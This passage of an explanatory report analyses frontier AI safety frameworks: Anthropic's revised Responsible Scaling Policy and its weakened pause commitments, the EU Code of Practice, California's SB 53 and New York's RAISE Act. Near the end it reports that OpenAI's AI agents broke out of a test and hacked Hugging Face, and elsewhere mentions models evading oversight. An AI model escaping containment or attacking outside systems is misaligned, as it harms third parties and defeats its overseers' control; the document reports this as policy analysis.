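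Two new kinds of document go with the policy. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets public goals that Anthropic grades itself on but doesn't treat as hard commitments. For example, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal in February 2026 to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as everyone in its bug bounty combined. The bug bounty pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic was moderately confident of succeeding by 1 January 2027 and finished on 6 October 2026. The goal was specific and Anthropic could have failed, so the Roadmap is more than a statement of good intentions. But if Anthropic had failed, nothing in the policy would have stopped it from releasing a model.

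Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. Each report must assess the risk that remains after safeguards, state whether Anthropic believes it has crossed its thresholds, and explain why the benefits justify going ahead. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its case on misalignment claim by claim and includes a section on limitations. If the case for proceeding depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

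### Anthropic's reasons and the case against them

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. One was that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Another reason was that governments had been slow to act on AI safety and the political climate had turned against regulation.

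The remaining reason was that a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards later models would need. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. If Anthropic stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would no longer be able to do safety research on leading models. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

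Only this last reason, about competitors, really supports dropping the promise to pause. Ambiguity about thresholds made it harder for Anthropic to persuade other people that a danger had arrived, but by its own account, the company applied the safeguards when it was unsure. Google DeepMind makes an argument similar to the one about competitors when it notes that some safeguards do much less good unless the whole industry adopts them. But Anthropic's argument rests on a prediction that pausing would change little about what others do, and the company has a strong commercial interest in believing that.

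Karnofsky, who had by then joined Anthropic, defended the new version in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, speaking for himself. He expected some people to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments". But he pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping to similar ones. He thought people could easily have got the mistaken impression that Anthropic was binding itself to those commitments.

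He is right about the text, and ARC Evals' original proposal also had an exception for dangerous competitors. But that exception was a last resort, and the developer had to declare it to the authorities. Until February 2026, pausing was Anthropic's default, and the company would have needed to change its policy to avoid it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* traces this commitment back to the first version. People who took the commitment at face value weren't being careless.

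The rewrite also confirms Habryka and Greenblatt's description of the requirements for later models as an IOU. Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each next level in advance in March 2025, and in 2026 it acknowledged that ASL-4 and above were still largely undefined. It could have defined them so that they were easy to comply with, but it thought that would undermine the spirit of the policy. Changing the policy openly was more honest, but Anthropic never wrote the part that would have been hardest to keep.

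### What remains of the if-then commitment

Version 3.4 still contains promises to delay, but they now depend on competitors as well as on Anthropic's own models. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic will delay development and deployment as needed in two situations:

- It has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
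- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall reduction of risk.

This leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor has weak safeguards, which is the situation Anthropic rewrote the policy to prepare for. It also leaves out cases where the evidence about competitors is unclear. Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the policy doesn't cover, but it doesn't commit to doing so. "If-then commitment" therefore describes versions 1.0 to 2.2 well, at least for the levels Anthropic had defined, but it now describes only two clauses in an appendix. For the rest of the document, "a safety plan with public reporting" would be more accurate.

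Anthropic disclosed in an amended prospectus on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which concluded with some uncertainty that the model itself had not met the threshold. Both can be true because Anthropic counts an expected doubling of progress as well as an observed one. But the promises to delay refer to particular models, so it isn't obvious whether the announcement triggered them.

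Outsiders can't easily check the decision either. The nonprofit METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that METR calculated a 1.97-fold acceleration from the private version of the report, almost exactly at the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models hadn't crossed it. METR had access to unpublished data, but the public doesn't have Anthropic's forecasts for future models, which the November decision is based on.

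Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay, along with a delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model. Anthropic's policy allowed these steps but did not require them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called them "voluntary and unilateral" and presented them as a start on following the legislation he would like to see. He still considered stopping AI development altogether infeasible and undesirable.

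## "Safety and security framework" and "frontier AI framework" as legal terms

The EU and California have each named the safety document they expect from leading AI developers. The EU calls it a "Safety and Security Framework", and California calls it a "frontier AI framework", a term New York has since adopted. Both terms resemble the older labels, but they have official definitions, and a company that ignores its own document may face a penalty.

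### The EU's Safety and Security Framework

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

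The Act doesn't mention a Safety and Security Framework. That term comes from the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, released on 10 July 2025, which sets out one way of meeting the Act's duties. Under the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), a signatory's framework has to describe:

- how the company assesses and reduces systemic risks
- when it will run lighter evaluations between full assessments
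- the risk tiers it uses to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and the safeguards it would need at each tier
- when it expects to have a model that goes beyond the highest tier its models have reached so far
- who is responsible for systemic risk within the company, and whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to go ahead
- how it will update the framework.

Measure 4.1 requires a signatory to define the tiers by what a model can do, though it may add other metrics, such as estimates of risk. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model hasn't reached. A signatory may use other criteria only where tiers don't suit a risk, and never for the four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A signatory may continue developing, selling or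 using a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable.

This is an if-then commitment, and in some ways it is stricter than the ones companies made voluntarily. Companies must include a tier their models haven't reached, which makes it harder to leave the next level undefined, as Anthropic did with ASL-4. But they still choose their own tiers and decide whether a risk is acceptable, so the Code can't guarantee that the tiers are set at the right levels.

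Signatories must give an unredacted copy of their framework to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, within five business days of confirming the framework or an update. They have to publish a summary only if, and to the extent that, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. A company may therefore have a complete EU framework that the public has never seen.

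METR (2025) has written an example of such a framework. Besides evaluations and safeguards, it has sections on allocating resources, promoting a healthy risk culture, responding to serious incidents, keeping records and logging changes.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must still meet its duties under the Act and show compliance some other way. Signing isn't conclusive proof of compliance. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined. Meta therefore made no commitment to produce a document called a Safety and Security Framework, but it has the same underlying duties for any model with systemic risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), those duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission was due to start enforcing them a year later. The maximum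 fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### From "safety and security protocol" to "frontier AI framework"

SB 1047, California's first attempt at a law of this kind, used the term "safety and security protocol" instead of "framework". The bill, titled the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow such a protocol. It defined the protocol as a set of "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing a model's risks throughout its life. The protocol had to make compliance a condition of training, operating or possessing the model. The bill would also have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

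Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and then convened a group of experts to advise on regulating frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). State senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, used the group's conclusions in a narrower bill, SB 53.

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 still required safety and security protocols, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Legislators replaced the term with "frontier AI framework" before the bill passed in September, as the successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show. They also dropped a requirement to describe testing procedures "in specific detail". They had already removed a plan for independent auditors to check, from 2030, whether developers were following their protocols.

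The new name, "frontier AI framework", is closer to what companies already called their documents. The legislators evidently agreed, since one of the law's findings is that major developers had already voluntarily established "frontier AI frameworks". The term can therefore refer loosely to documents from before the law, or strictly to the document the law requires. Meta had used Frontier AI Framework as a title since February 2025, seven months before SB 53 became law, so the title alone doesn't show that a document was written to comply with the law.

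### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires every "large frontier developer" to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. The developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must report critical safety incidents and publish information about new models but don't need a framework.

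The law defines the framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which repeats part of SB 1047's definition. It must describe how the developer approaches ten matters:

1. Using national and international standards and industry best practice.
2. Setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them.
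3. Applying safeguards based on those assessments.
4. Reviewing the assessments and safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company.
5. Using third parties to assess risks and safeguards.
6. Updating the framework.
7. Securing unreleased model weights.
8. Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents.
9. Making sure, through internal governance, that all of this happens.
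10. Managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

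These definitions differ from the companies' own. OpenAI sets a much higher bar for severe harm, so a danger could be catastrophic under California's definition but not severe under OpenAI's. Google DeepMind's document covers harmful manipulation, which isn't on California's list.

SB 53 also doesn't set the thresholds, define which safeguards are good enough, or require a promise to pause, so a developer could comply with a fairly undemanding framework. But the developer has to keep the promises it publishes in that framework. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow the framework. This gives companies an incentive to promise less, because an ambitious framework creates more ways to break the law than a vague one. For a company with more than $500 million in revenue, $1 million is very little, so the bad publicity would probably hurt more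 than the fine.

A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can redact the public version to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

### New York's change of term

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act changed terms in the same way after it was signed. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 required "safety and security protocols", according to a summary on JD Supra. On 27 March 2026, she signed amendments that brought the act much closer to California's law, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the original text, adopted the term "frontier AI framework"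 and copied California's definition word for word.

The framework must cover the same ten matters in both states, but New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" them, while California requires them to describe how they "approach" them. New York's law may therefore require a fuller document. Its maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident in New York, compared with 15 days in California.

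New York's framework requirement, in the section of the law titled *Transparency requirements* (New York State Senate, 2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 no company can have broken it. But EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state has already opened registration for large developers and set up an enforcement team.

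State law on this subject is still changing. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In May 2026, a New York senator introduced a bill to set minimum standards for frontier AI frameworks, which would address the main weakness of both states' laws. However, Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warns that both laws could conflict with an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI rules they consider too burdensome.

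### Several documents from one company

Anthropic responded to SB 53 by writing a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. It published this on 19 December 2025 and was the first major AI company to set out how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic said the new framework would cover SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". The Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary safety policy, reflecting what Anthropic thinks best practice should be, even where this differs from what regulators require.

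Anthropic's compliance framework and its Responsible Scaling Policy cover many of the same topics. The compliance framework deals with cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. It also sets out capability tiers and explains how Anthropic protects model weights and responds to incidents. The two documents differ in their legal status and in the rules for changing them. The Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary, and Anthropic replaced most of its if-then commitments in February 2026. SB 53's rule about publishing and justifying changes applies to the compliance framework.

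In its December announcement, Anthropic argued that SB 53 would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as models became more capable or competition grew. But a company can still abandon a commitment in its legal framework if it publishes the change and gives a reason, as long as the rest of the framework still covers the ten matters.

It is less clear which document OpenAI and Google DeepMind each use as their frontier AI framework under SB 53. The law allows a company to use one document for both purposes, whatever its title. OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, five months before SB 53 became law, so OpenAI can't have written it to address the final list of ten matters, but the company may still rely on it. Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework in April 2026, after the law took effect, but the date doesn't show whether this is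 its legal document. For either company, readers can look for a statement that identifies a particular document as its SB 53 framework.

### If a company "broke its safety framework"

Suppose a newspaper reports in December 2026 that Anthropic "broke its safety framework" by releasing a model without a promised safeguard. Whether Anthropic broke the law depends first on where it made the promise.

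| Where Anthropic made the promise | What breaking it would mean |
|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy | A broken voluntary commitment, and not in itself a breach of SB 53's duty to follow a framework |
| Frontier Compliance Framework | A violation of SB 53, with a penalty of up to $1 million |
| The framework it gives the EU's AI Office | A breach of the Code of Practice, and possibly of the AI Act if Anthropic has also failed in its duties under the Act |

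The same promise may appear in more than one of these documents. "Safety framework" could also mean the document Anthropic promised in Seoul, which has no legal force of its own. The reader would then need the version that applied on the day of the release. Because California gives companies 30 days to publish a material change, the version on Anthropic's website might not have been current.

SB 53 also restricts what a developer can say in its voluntary policy. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how the developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever it makes them, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. If Anthropic had said a safeguard was in place when it knew otherwise, it could have violated SB 53 without breaching its compliance framework. Sincerely describing a plan and later changing it would be different.

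In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model (Fortune, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim*, 2026). It was the first model OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, and the Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, which OpenAI hadn't applied. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. The allegation is correct only if the Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's frontier AI framework under SB 53 and required the safeguards in this case.

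California sued OpenAI in November 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state had decided that the incident didn't meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the suit instead alleges a public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits fraudulent business practices. Attorney General Rob Bonta argues that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. If the court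 accepts Bonta's argument, a company could be liable for misleading safety promises even if it made them only in a voluntary document.
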